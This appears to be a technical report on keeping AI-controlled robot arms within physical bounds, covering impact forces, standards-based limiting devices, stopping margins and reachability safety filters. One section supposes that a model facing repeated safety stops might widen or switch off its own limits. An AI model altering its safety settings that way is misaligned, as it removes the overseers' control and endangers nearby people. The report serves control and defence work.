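The peak force in a collision depends largely on the arm's speed and its effective mass, which is how heavy the arm seems at the point of contact. Effective mass includes the spinning parts of the motors, called rotors, whose inertia is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. A motor with 80:1 gearing therefore adds 6,400 times its rotor's inertia to the joint, while one with 5:1 gearing adds 25 times.

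Morgan and colleagues swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrists of two robot arms whose motors were only holding up the arms' weight. AthenaZero, whose shoulder motors have 5:1 gearing, had an effective mass of 0.83 kg, and the peak force was 124 N. A Franka FR3, a common research arm with much higher gearing, had an effective mass of 3.3 kg, and the peak force was 208 N.

The motors were not pushing in either case, so a lower torque limit would not have softened either blow. Software that senses a collision and makes the arm yield can reduce the force that follows, but it can't act before contact. Morgan and colleagues point out that many arms sold for work alongside people depend on such programmed safeguards rather than on low inertia. Lower speeds do reduce the force of the first impact, and for a springy contact, halving the speed halves the peak force.

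### Payload and speed limits

A payload rating is a poor upper bound on an arm's force, because it states how much the arm can carry under specified conditions rather than the most it could ever lift. AthenaZero's motors overheat if it holds more than 2 kg at full extension for long, but it can briefly hold much more. The shoulder's peak torque of 90 N·m balances about 130 N at the hand, the weight of about 13 kg, before subtracting the arm's own weight. Weaker joints farther along the arm may reach their limits first.

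Even this peak depends on the motor drivers, which can be replaced. Morgan and colleagues used off-the-shelf drivers that supply at most 70 A, although the motors can take 130 A for short periods. Stronger drivers would make the arm stronger without changing its workspace.

A speed limit is more useful, because it also limits throws. Solving the range formula for speed shows how fast the gripper may move if nothing is to land more than $R$ from the release point:

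$$v = \sqrt{g\left(\sqrt{R^2 + h^2} - h\right)}.$$

To keep an object released from a height of 1 m from landing more than half a metre away, the robot must release it at no more than 1.1 m/s. The limit is 2.0 m/s for a distance of 1 m and 3.5 m/s for 2 m. It must apply to the fastest-moving point of whatever the robot holds, not just to the gripper. With a 0.5 m stick in the gripper and joint speeds of one radian per second, the far end of the stick can move at 2.3 m/s, although the arm's tip never exceeds 1.3 m/s.

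Limits on speed and torque support a safety claim only if the policy can't change them. Written instructions to the model are a much weaker safeguard. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) added a safety rule to the prompts of models that plan robot forces. The rate of harmful plans was still 19%, down from 53%, and the rate of helpful plans fell from 50% to 38%.

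## How are limits on reach enforced on real robots?

Factories confine robots with steel stops, switches, safety controllers and fences, and they were confining robots long before learned policies controlled any. This equipment can also confine an AI-controlled robot, as long as the AI can't change it.

### Four spaces

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, defines three spaces, each inside the one before:

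- The maximum space is everything that the robot's moving parts can sweep, including the end-effector, the workpiece and any attachments.
- The restricted space is the part of the maximum space to which limiting devices confine the robot.
- The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot actually uses while it runs its program.

OSHA's drawing also shows a safeguarded space. In a December 2025 draft of its vocabulary, ISO defines this as the space where safeguards are active, often the area inside a fence. To protect people, the safeguarded space must contain the whole restricted space, but it can be smaller than the maximum space. A factory that uses limiting devices can therefore put its fence closer to the robot.

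Suppose the two-link arm has a 0.1 m gripper and holds a 0.2 m part, both in line with the forearm, so its maximum space has a radius of 1.2 m. If steel stops then limit the shoulder to 90° either way instead of 170°, the arm can still reach 0.7 m behind the base by pointing its upper link left and bending its elbow. The fence at the back can therefore move in from 1.2 m, but only to 0.7 m plus some clearance.

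ISO's draft also defines a "working space", the space that a reference point on the wrist can sweep, and notes that it is smaller than the space the whole arm can sweep. A fence placed at the reach measured to the wrist would therefore be too close to the robot.

A conventional program commands a fixed set of motions, so an engineer can run it and trace the robot's operating space. If the robot runs a learned policy instead, its motions aren't fixed in advance, so the fence around the robot has to enclose the whole restricted space, even if the robot seems to use little of it.

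### Four kinds of limits

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the robot itself and has clauses on mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic limiting. Part 2 covers the complete installation. The table shows how each kind of limit generally works.

| Kind of limit | What stops the arm | What has to fail | Cost in flexibility |
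|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A solid block in the path of a joint | The block or its bolts | Somebody has to move the block with tools |
| Electro-mechanical | The brakes, after a joint trips a switch | The switch, its wiring or the brakes | Somebody has to move the switch or its trigger |
| Software-based | The motors or brakes, after a safety controller orders a stop | The sensors, the controller, its settings or the brakes | Very little, since the limit is a stored number |
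| Dynamic | Usually the same as for a software-based limit | Any of those, or the signal that selects the limit | Least of all, since the limit changes while the robot works |

A strong enough mechanical stop holds even if the controller crashes or the policy drives the motor into it at full power. The energy it must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so a test at half speed applies only a quarter of the energy. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), now archived, recommended stops that limit the robot's motion at its rated load and maximum speed. The main drawback is that each stop limits only one joint, so the remaining space may have an awkward shape, as it did behind the two-link arm.

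Software can enforce a limit of almost any shape, such as a box around a valve that no part of the tool may enter. Many robots also have ordinary software limits that keep a program from driving a joint into its stops. These limits are useful, but a safety claim needs one that meets a stated standard of reliability and that the policy can't alter.

Dynamic limits suit a robot that serves two loading stations. While a worker loads one station, the limit keeps the robot out of it, and when the worker moves to the other station, the limit switches too. The robot can use only part of the space at any moment, but over a day it can reach both stations. A bound meant to protect a fixed object, such as a gas valve, therefore has to be the union of all the spaces the system can select.

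OSHA notes that the robot's program may redefine the restricted space as it runs. This needs care when a learned policy replaces that program, because the policy could then be setting its own limits.

Official definitions of a limiting device have become less strict about its independence from the robot's software. OSHA's glossary requires the device to be independent of both the control program, which the manufacturer supplies, and the application program, which defines the task. A 2009 draft of the ISO standard had the same requirement, but the edition that followed, *Robots and robotic devices* (2011), omits it, as does the December 2025 vocabulary draft. ISO may have made this change to allow software limits. The older definition is the better test for a robot controlled by a learned policy, because a limit that depends on the policy's own software can't bound what the policy does.

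### What "safety-rated" means

A software limit is only as reliable as the computer that enforces it. A safety-rated function has to meet a specified level of reliability, and it often does so with two channels. Each channel reads its own joint sensors, calculates the arm's position on its own processor and can cut the power by itself. If the two calculated positions differ, the robot stops. One broken sensor therefore doesn't disable the limit, and the mismatch reveals the fault before a second one occurs.

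Engineers grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities per hour that the function will fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when needed. At PL d, the probability is below one in a million. A robot running nonstop would average more than a century between such failures, but a fleet of 10,000 could have up to 88 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because the arm may not be near its limit at the time, but regular testing is still worthwhile.

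IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO committee on robotics, explains how the 2025 edition changed the requirements. The previous edition required PL d for safety-related control functions generally. The new one sets a default level for each function. For example, the default is PL d for the protective stop, which a safeguard triggers, and PL c for the emergency stop. A designer can depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment.

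The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots, for which PL b is usually enough. At PL b, dangerous failures can be ten times as frequent as at PL d. ELE Times, a trade magazine, gives the thresholds for this class as less than 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N. Such a robot can hardly injure anyone with its own weight and force, but it could still turn on a gas tap. OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of only 3 kg can have very dangerous uses. It is therefore important to check the performance level of a small robot's software limit before relying on it to keep the robot away from a dangerous control.

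### The stopping margin

Every limit except a solid stop has to act before the arm gets to the boundary, because the arm keeps moving while the system reacts and the brakes work. If the arm moves at speed $v$, the system takes time $t$ to react and the brakes slow the arm at rate $a$, the arm travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

past the point that triggered the stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 5 m/s², this is 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 m. The trigger point has to be at least that far inside the boundary.

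| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 cm | 22.5 cm | 37.5 cm |
| 3.0 m/s | 30 cm | 90 cm | 120 cm |

On a robot with a 0.9 m reach, a margin of 37.5 cm would make much of the workspace unusable, so a lower speed limit may be better.

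The formula assumes that the arm doesn't speed up during the reaction time, but the policy might be accelerating the arm as it passes the trigger point. If the arm accelerates at 5 m/s² for that tenth of a second, it is moving at 2 m/s when the brakes engage, and the total stopping distance grows from 37.5 to 57.5 cm. The calculation should therefore use the highest speed the arm could have when braking starts, unless a separate safety function keeps the arm at or below 1.5 m/s.

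The same calculation works for angles. Suppose a switch replaces the steel stop on the two-link arm's shoulder, which turns at one radian per second and brakes at 5 rad/s². With the same reaction time, the shoulder turns another 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 radians, or about 11.5°, after the switch trips. If the switch trips at 90°, the shoulder can turn to 101.5°, and the part in the gripper can reach 0.8 m behind the base instead of 0.7 m. To keep the shoulder within 90°, the switch has to trip at 78.5°.

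OSHA accounts for this by drawing the boundary of the restricted space at the farthest point the robot can reach after the limiting device has acted. Software limits may be less clear because, according to the 2011 ISO standard, a safety-rated one might mark either the point where the stop begins or a line the robot never crosses. In the example at 1.5 m/s, confusing the two would put the boundary 37.5 cm from where the installer thinks it is.

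Braking has to be measured with the real load because the same brakes take longer to stop a heavier arm. The 2025 edition of Part 1 includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and OSHA recommends that employers keep checking stopping performance after installation. The 1987 guidelines warn that cutting the power can make the arm drop or fling the workpiece, and recommend active braking instead.

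### How a limit stops being valid without an alarm

A performance level describes how reliably the equipment works, not whether its settings are correct. Both channels of a safety controller normally use the same stored settings, so if a setting is wrong, both calculate the same wrong position, and the robot keeps running because their results match.

One such setting is the tool centre point (TCP), which gives the position of the tool's working end relative to the wrist. If the TCP is set for a 10 cm gripper and someone fits a 25 cm tool, the real tip is up to 15 cm beyond the position the controller calculates, so a limit on the tip's position acts up to 15 cm too late. A limit on a joint angle still acts at the right angle, but the longer tool sweeps a larger area.

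A wrong payload setting can have a similar effect if the stopping margin depends on it. Suppose the margin assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the robot is carrying a heavier part and can brake at only 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, it needs 52.5 cm to stop instead of 37.5 cm.

The controller usually measures positions from the robot's base, so if the table under the arm slides 20 cm, the entire restricted space moves with it while the fence stays where it was. Turning the table by 5° shifts a point 0.9 m away by about 8 cm. A base designed to move, such as one on a rail, also adds its speed to the arm's. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says manufacturers now have to tell installers how to make the speed limit cover this combined motion, and calls the task a head-scratcher.

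These changes may not trigger an alarm. OSHA suggests monitoring the checksum of the safety settings, a short number calculated from all of them, to see quickly whether anyone has changed a setting since the last inspection. This works best if somebody keeps a copy of the correct number away from the robot. But a matching checksum shows only that the settings haven't changed, and they can still be out of date if somebody has swapped the gripper or moved the table.

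A physical check catches more of these errors. With nobody inside the fence, an engineer can drive the arm slowly towards each boundary and measure where the tip of the actual tool stops. It makes sense to repeat this after every change of tool, load or position. The low-speed test checks the geometry, but the stopping margin needs its own test at full speed and load.

### Why the AI should not be able to change its limits

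If the software that runs the policy can change the safety settings, the bound no longer holds for every policy. Let $W(s)$ be the space to which the robot is confined under settings $s$, and let $S$ be all the settings that the policy's software can choose. The only bound that holds regardless of the policy's behaviour is then

$$\bigcup_{s \in S} W(s).$$

If the software can switch the limit off, this union is the whole maximum space, however well the limit has worked in tests.

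If safety stops keep interrupting a task, even a model with no hostile intent might treat the limit as a fault and widen it, if it can write and run its own programs. An ordinary software update could also overwrite the settings by mistake. A safety controller that accepts no changes from the policy's computer prevents both.

A robot that changes its own tools needs different tool center point (TCP) and payload settings for each one, but the policy doesn't need write access to those settings. An engineer can check and store a set for each tool, and the safety controller can select the right set by reading a coded connector on the tool. The robot can then change tools without a call to an engineer each time, and that convenience is the best argument for giving the software access. The policy can still choose a tool, but it can't change the tool length that the safety controller uses. The overall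 bound is the union of the bounds for a few known tools, which an engineer can calculate in advance.

Read-only access doesn't raise the same problem and can be useful. For example, software could compare the payload setting with the load the motors seem to be carrying and warn someone if they differ.

A robot could also gain access to its controls by physically reaching them. The 1987 guidelines recommend putting the main control panel outside the robot's reach, where an operator can see the robot. That advice was meant to protect the operator, but it also prevents the arm from pressing the panel's buttons. The portable control unit for programming the robot should not be left within the arm's reach either.

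### Where the standards apply

ISO 10218 was written for factories. Its introduction describes workplaces that the public can't enter freely, where ISO expects the people near the robot to be working adults. According to ISO's summary, Part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and medical, military and several other uses. Part 2 therefore doesn't cover a kitchen robot in a private home, even if it would cover the same arm in a factory.

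The exclusion matters because homes lack many of the usual safeguards. A factory can fence off a robot, train everyone who works near it and lock the power off during repairs. Few families would accept a fence in their kitchen, and a child who walks in has no training. The 2011 edition said that its principles could also be used for non-industrial robots, and reach and stopping distance are calculated the same way for both.

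Part 2 also does not cover the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. For a mobile robot, ISO's vocabulary draft defines the maximum space as everywhere the robot could theoretically travel. It allows the restricted space to be defined by markers on floors and walls or by limits in the robot's internal map. These are much weaker than a steel stop unless a safety-rated system enforces them, because the robot has to detect the marker or locate itself on the map, and an error in either can take it outside the restricted space.

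A humanoid working in a factory might count as an industrial robot under ISO's definition, which includes arms fixed to a mobile platform. But leaving out its mobility ignores the risk that it falls on somebody. Cutting power, the usual response to a crossed limit, may even cause a fall, since a two-legged robot can't balance without power. ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, and has been developing another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

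In the European Union, the 2025 editions of both parts became harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the requirements they cover in the directive. The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive in January 2027, so manufacturers will have to check whether the standards are also listed under the regulation.

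Standards change more slowly than AI models. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years.

### Accidents inside the robot's space

A limit on reach protects people who stay outside it, but many accidents happen to people who have entered the area inside it. OSHA's 1987 guidelines cite Swedish and Japanese studies that found many robot accidents happened during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair, not during normal operation. OSHA's current manual repeats this finding but doesn't give the studies' figures.

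The guidelines also describe ten accidents from Japan, Sweden and the United States. In eight of them, the worker was adjusting, programming or servicing equipment, had just finished doing so, or was trying to remove or retrieve a part. One worker reached for a part without shutting off the power and caught his hand between the robot's arm and the unit it was assembling. Another was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch.

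In the remaining two cases, a faulty welding robot flung a worker against another machine, and an operator entered a robot's space while it was running and was pinned against a post called a "safety pole". OSHA's current manual describes what appears to be the second accident and lists inadequate fencing and the pole's position among the possible causes. The robot's back end caught the operator, and a map of the gripper's reach would have left that part out.

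Only two of the ten descriptions mention a robot behaving erratically, and none mentions an arm going past a limit. The workers were already within the robot's reach, so a correct limit would not have been enough to protect them. These are ten selected cases from the 1980s, so they can't show how often each kind of accident happens.

Learned policies could require people to enter the robot's workspace more often. Suppose a robot handles 500 parts a day. If it drops one part in a thousand, somebody has to go in to retrieve a part about once every two days. If a less reliable policy drops one in twenty, somebody has to go in 25 times a day. Even if each visit is no more dangerous, people are exposed to the danger 50 times as often.

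A gate that stops the robot when opened helps, but the robot also has to stay stopped. The current manual describes a worwho cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector caused the sensor to send the signal that let the robot resume, and the robot struck him. A learned policy that keeps sending commands during a stop could cause the same kind of accident if the controller carries them out as soon as the sensor clears.

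When somebody has to work inside with the power on, OSHA calls for manual mode, which limits the robot to 250 mm/s. At that speed, the arm in the earlier example stops within about 3 cm. The worker has to hold a three-position switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or squeeze harder. OSHA's glossary also describes a single point of control, meaning that only one source can start the robot and no other can override it. While a person is inside, that source has to be the person's control unit, not the policy. For repairs that don't need power, it is safer to switch the robot off and lock the switch so that neither a colleague nor the policy can turn it back on.

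## Can a learned policy be held inside a limit while it moves?

A fixed limit has to allow for everything a robot might do in a day, so it contains much of what the robot could damage. A program can use the arm's current position and speed to compute a far smaller limit for the next fraction of a second, then recompute it as the arm moves. If this program checks every command before the motors receive it, the policy can work close to a window or a person, and the program can still stop the arm before it hits either.

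### The next fifth of a second

With its joints limited to 1 rad/s, the two-link arm's tip can travel at most 0.26 m in 0.2 s, so the tip's time-bounded reachable set lies within a disc of that radius around its starting position. The elbow moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, so its disc has a radius of 0.1 m.

Knowing the joints' current speeds tightens the bound. Suppose both joints are at rest and can accelerate or decelerate at no more than 5 rad/s². In 0.2 s, each joint turns at most 0.1 radians, and the tip travels at most 13 cm.

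By the end of that time, however, both joints may be turning at 1 rad/s. They need another 0.2 s to stop, during which the tip can travel another 13 cm. A program that checked only the next 0.2 s could approve a command that leaves the tip moving at full speed 1 cm from a window. The check therefore has to cover the arm's motion until the arm stops.

### Zonotopes

Discs are easy to compute but wasteful, because an arm that is moving quickly to the right can't suddenly be on the left. Many programs use zonotopes instead. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a weighted sum of fixed directions $g_i$, called generators:

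$$Z = \left\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\right\}.$$

In a plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon. For example, a zonotope with centre (0.60, 0) and generators (0.10, 0), (0, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.03), all in metres, extends right to 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.73 m, so it can't touch a wall at 0.75 m. This check requires only addition, not a search through the points inside.

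Zonotopes are also easy to rotate and add. A program rotates a zonotope by rotating its centre and each generator. It adds every point of one zonotope to every point of another by adding the centres and combining the generators into one list. Forward kinematics consists of rotating links and adding them end to end, so zonotopes suit robot arms well.

A turning joint follows a curve, but zonotopes have flat sides, so they can't match its motion exactly. As the shoulder turns from 0 to 0.2 radians, its cosine falls from 1 to 0.980 and its sine rises from 0 to 0.199. An upright box around these values also contains the corner (1, 0.199), which is 1.02 from the origin. No real rotation has those values, and using them would stretch the 0.5 m upper link to 0.51 m. This error is safe because it overestimates the arm's reach, and it is tiny over short time steps. At 1 rad/s, the stretch over 0.01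 s is only 0.005%.

### Bounding a whole arm

Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, built a planner called ARMTD on this idea. Each of its plans lasts one second. In the first half-second, every joint has a constant acceleration that the planner can choose, and in the second half-second, every joint brakes to a stop. ARMTD works in four steps:

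1. Before the robot starts work, compute zonotopes that contain each joint's cosine and sine during every hundredth of a second, for a range of starting speeds and accelerations.
2. While the robot is running, select the part of each zonotope that matches the joint's actual speed.
3. Convert these into sets of rotations and apply them to zonotopes that enclose the links, working outwards from the base. This gives a volume for each link in each hundredth of a second.
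4. Search for accelerations at which none of these volumes touches an obstacle.

The link volumes keep the accelerations as adjustable weights. Choosing a value for each weight shrinks each volume to the part that belongs to one plan, so the planner can compare many plans without rebuilding the volumes.

On a graphics card, building the volumes took 10 to 20 ms, and comparing them with 20 obstacles took about as long. The search for a safe plan took another 100 to 200 ms when it succeeded. If ARMTD finds no plan within half a second, the arm carries out the braking half of its previous plan. The planner has already checked that part, so the arm stops without hitting anything, provided the obstacles haven't moved.

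In 100 simulated scenes with random boxes, ARMTD reached the goal 84 times, stopped short of it 16 times and never collided with anything. CHOMP, a widely used planner that penalizes collisions instead of forbidding them, reached the goal 82 times and produced paths with collisions in the other 18 scenes.

Holmes and colleagues also tried seven harder tasks, such as reaching through a small window. ARMTD needs another program to suggest intermediate targets. When that program drew a straight line to the goal, the arm stopped safely in all seven tasks but completed none. With a sampling planner that kept only the end-effector clear of obstacles, the arm completed five tasks, again without a collision. A learned policy could also suggest the targets, and the safety argument wouldn't depend on whether its suggestions were good.

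That argument depends on the robot following its plan. Holmes and colleagues cite controllers that keep each joint within 0.01 radians of its planned position. On the two-link arm, errors of that size in both joints could move the tip by 13 mm, so the obstacles need that much extra margin. The arm must also be able to brake as hard as the plan assumes. The paper lists a top joint speed of π rad/s and an acceleration limit of π/3 rad/s². At that rate a joint would need three seconds to stop from full speed, but the plan allows half a second. Anyone who reuses these settings should check how hard the real arm can brake.

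ARMTD assumes that every obstacle's position is known and that the obstacles stand still. In the hardware tests, a motion-capture system tracked objects that people suddenly put in the arm's way, and ARMTD treated those objects as fixed during each plan. Holmes and colleagues did not test it around people.

### A shield around the policy

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich applies the same reasoning to individual commands. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, a safety filter that runs between the policy and the motors. On their robot it repeats these steps about 167 times a second:

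1. Compute the next short step of the motion that the policy has asked for.
2. Add a braking manoeuvre that starts at the end of this step and brings the robot to a standstill.
3. Check the whole sequence for unsafe contact with people.
4. If the sequence passes, carry out the step. If it fails, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last sequence that passed.

If the robot starts at rest, it always has a verified way to stop. It takes a new step only if that step has its own verified stop. Otherwise, the previous verified stop is still available. This holds whatever action the policy outputs.

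Suppose the two-link arm's tip is moving towards a window at 1.3 m/s, and a similar shield protects fixed objects. The arm needs up to 13 cm to stop, and the tip covers another 8 mm during one step of the shield. The shield therefore lets the arm continue at full speed until the tip is about 14 cm from the glass. At a tenth of that speed, the tip can get to within about 2 mm before the shield has to brake. A fixed margin would always have to be large enough for the highest speed.

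The braking manoeuvre keeps the arm on the path it was already following, so it doesn't swing to one side as it slows down. The shield can also run much faster than the policy, so it can react to a person who walks in before the policy makes its next decision.

### Keeping a distance from people

People move, so the check needs a bound on where they could be as well. The established method is speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before a person can reach it. The distance at which the stop has to begin is

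$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b + C + Z.$$

The first term is the distance a person moving at speed $v_h$ can cover during the system's reaction time $t_r$ and the robot's braking time $t_b$. The next two terms are the distances the robot travels while the system reacts, at speed $v_r$, and while the robot brakes. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can get past a sensor before it is detected, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

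We use the stopping figures from the previous section, a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 5 m/s², and assume the person moves at 1.6 m/s, the speed Thumm and colleagues take from a safety standard. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s takes 0.3 s to brake, so the first three terms are 0.64, 0.15 and 0.225 m, or about 1.02 m. At 0.25 m/s, they add up to only 0.27 m, and almost 90% of that is the person's movement. Slowing the robot further would therefore save very little space.

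The simplest version of this method stops the robot whenever anybody comes within a fixed distance. A dynamic version computes the volumes that the person and the robot could occupy before the robot stops, and brakes only if those volumes overlap. The robot can then keep working when a person is as close as about 20 cm, but it needs continuous measurements of the person's position.

### Allowing gentle contact

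SARA shield also allows some contact if the robot is moving slowly enough not to injure anybody. The safe speed depends on whether the person can move away. A free hand moves back when the robot bumps it, but a hand trapped against a table can't.

The shield treats trapping as possible unless it can rule that out. For example, it rules out trapping against a table if the person can't reach the table in time, if the gap between the robot and the table is wider than the body part, or if the whole robot link is moving away from the table. It also checks for gaps between two links of the robot. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape.

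For a tool with a sharp edge, the energy limit is 0.02 J for a trapped hand and 0.375 J for a free one. In one contact test, the robot, a Schunk LWA 4P, had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, at which these limits correspond to about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s. For the face, even the blunt-tool limit is 0.11 J, or 0.23 m/s, so the standard's general speed limit of 0.25 m/s for work near people would be slightly too fast.

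To compare this shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, next to a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its path under each method, as a share of the distance it would have covered without protection. The table gives the averages for a blunt tool over 30 three-minute recordings.

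| Method | Share of the path covered | Safe under the stated assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic speed and separation monitoring | 59.2% | Yes |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
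| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they had no reason to avoid it or get in its way. But a test with a moving robot gave similar results, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for dynamic separation monitoring.

Thumm and colleagues also measured the forces when the robot pressed four differently shaped tools against a sensor that imitates human tissue. No force exceeded its limit for any of the five body parts they considered. They entered the imaginary person's position by hand for these tests, so the results support the calculation of energy and force but not the tracking of people.

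The guarantee holds only if the tracking error has a known bound, nobody approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, and nobody deliberately moves into harmful contact. Someone who stumbles towards the robot could break the last two conditions. The guarantee also covers only the initial impact, so a separate system has to release a hand that the robot has trapped.

The tool's shape matters more when an AI model decides what the robot picks up. The energy limit for trapping a hand is 0.49 J with a blunt gripper and 0.02 J with a sharp edge. If the robot picks up a kitchen knife while the shield is still set for a blunt gripper, the shield allows almost 25 times the limit for a sharp edge.

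### Checking a language model's plans

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a reachability check for robots driven by a general-purpose language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the robot's position, distance readings and goal as text, and outputs speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. The robots were a small two-wheeled robot in simulation and a real model car, not robot arms.

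Their method doesn't need equations for how the robot moves. Before the tests, they recorded 600 steps of noisy commands and movements in an empty space. They assume that the robot's next state is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the current state, $u_k$ the command, $f$ an unknown function and $w_k$ noise that always stays within a known zonotope. For each step of the plan, the program fits a linear model to the recordings and uses it to predict a zonotope of possible states. It then enlarges this zonotope to allow for the noise, for the errors of the linear model and for gaps between the recorded states.

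If the zonotope touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan in small steps to move the zonotope clear. If this doesn't work in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. Hafez and colleagues prove that the robot then never hits anything, and they report no collisions in their tests. Each check took 0.04 to 0.22 s, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan.

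The allowance for gaps in the data depends on the greatest distance from any possible state and command to the nearest recorded pair, and on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly $f$ can change between them. Hafez and colleagues estimate the constant from the recordings and assume that they have enough data for a valid bound. A finite set of samples can miss the place where $f$ changes fastest, just as a sampled map can miss a reachable cell. If the estimate is too low, the predicted zonotope may be too small to be an outer bound.

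This problem would be worse for an arm. The wheeled robots have a state of four numbers and take two commands. An arm with seven joints has a state of 14 numbers (the position and speed of each joint) and takes seven commands, for 21 numbers in all. Trying every combination of just two values for each number would take more than two million recordings. It makes sense to use equations where reliable ones exist, as they do for the geometry of most arms.

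The proof also assumes that the robot instantly detects every obstacle. In one of the simulated scenes, the robot had 19 distance readings spread over 90°, or one every 5°. Two metres away, neighbouring readings are about 17 cm apart, so a chair leg could go undetected between them. The robot could then hit the chair even if the reachability calculation is correct.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A vision-language model describes what the camera sees, and a program turns the description into a floor plan with obstacles and a safe corridor. A language model then picks one of a few options, such as proceeding or stopping, but neither model can send commands to the motors.

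A separate program computes where each robot could go in the next 1.5 s. It approves a movement only if the robot stays inside the corridor and clear of every obstacle, and if the two robots can't meet. This time the calculation uses simple equations of motion with a fixed bound on disturbances, not recorded data. Approved commands also expire, so a robot doesn't act on outdated information about the room.

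The program enlarges each obstacle to allow for the robot's size, delays, and errors in the robot's position and the camera's measurements, then adds a safety margin. But it can enlarge only the obstacles that the vision-language model has identified, so it leaves no clearance around a glass door that the model misses. The tests covered 1,953 decisions in about 65 seconds of operation. Dwedar and colleagues caution that their precautions don't amount to formal safety certification.

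### Control barrier functions

Another kind of filter slows the robot down gradually as it approaches an obstacle. It uses a safety margin $h$, which is positive when the robot is clear of the obstacle and zero when it touches. The filter lets a command through only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that somebody chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If commands that meet this condition are always available, $h$ is a control barrier function.

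If the margin is the distance from the two-link arm's tip to a window, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 20 cm from the glass and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 5 cm away. Starting from 20 cm, the margin after $t$ seconds is at least $0.2\,e^{-2t}$ metres, even if the policy always commands full speed. The tip is still at least 2.7 cm away after one second, and it never reaches the glass.

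The filter changes the policy's command as little as it can. Suppose the tip is 10 cm from the window, and the policy's command would move it towards the glass at 0.5 m/s and along it at 0.3 m/s. If we measure the change at the tip, the closest allowed command slows the approach to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along the glass unchanged. A shield would run the original command until the last moment and then stop the arm.

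This kind of filter checks only the present rate of change, so whoever sets $\alpha$ has to account for how hard the arm can brake. A tip that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at $\alpha^2 h$. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second and 20 cm to go, this is 0.8 m/s². With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, the tip could approach at 2 m/s from the same distance, if its joints allowed it, and would then have to brake at 20 m/s². If the arm can't brake that hard, it hits the window even though the filter approved every command.

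### Filters for VLA models

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues use this method on π0.5, the vision-language-action model whose skill at reaching for moved objects came up earlier. Their filter, described in *VLPSA* (2026), builds its safety margin from depth cameras. A program marks which cells of a grid are occupied and then solves Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \qquad f < 0,$$

with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. The result resembles a rubber sheet that somebody has pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. It gives one smooth margin for the whole scene, however many objects are in it. The program keeps solving the equation as objects move.

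A margin for the gripper alone wouldn't stop the elbow from hitting a person, so Wilkinson and colleagues spread sample points over the whole surface of the arm and apply the condition to each one. They also enlarge every obstacle by the spacing of the samples to cover the surface between the points. The balls around the grid points serve the same purpose in the section on proving a place out of reach.

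When the robot grasps something, the filter adds sample points on a simple shape that encloses the object. This protects the object and whatever it might hit, but only if the shape contains the whole object and the object doesn't move in the gripper. A screwdriver that swings from its shaft or a hose that trails behind the hand doesn't meet these conditions.

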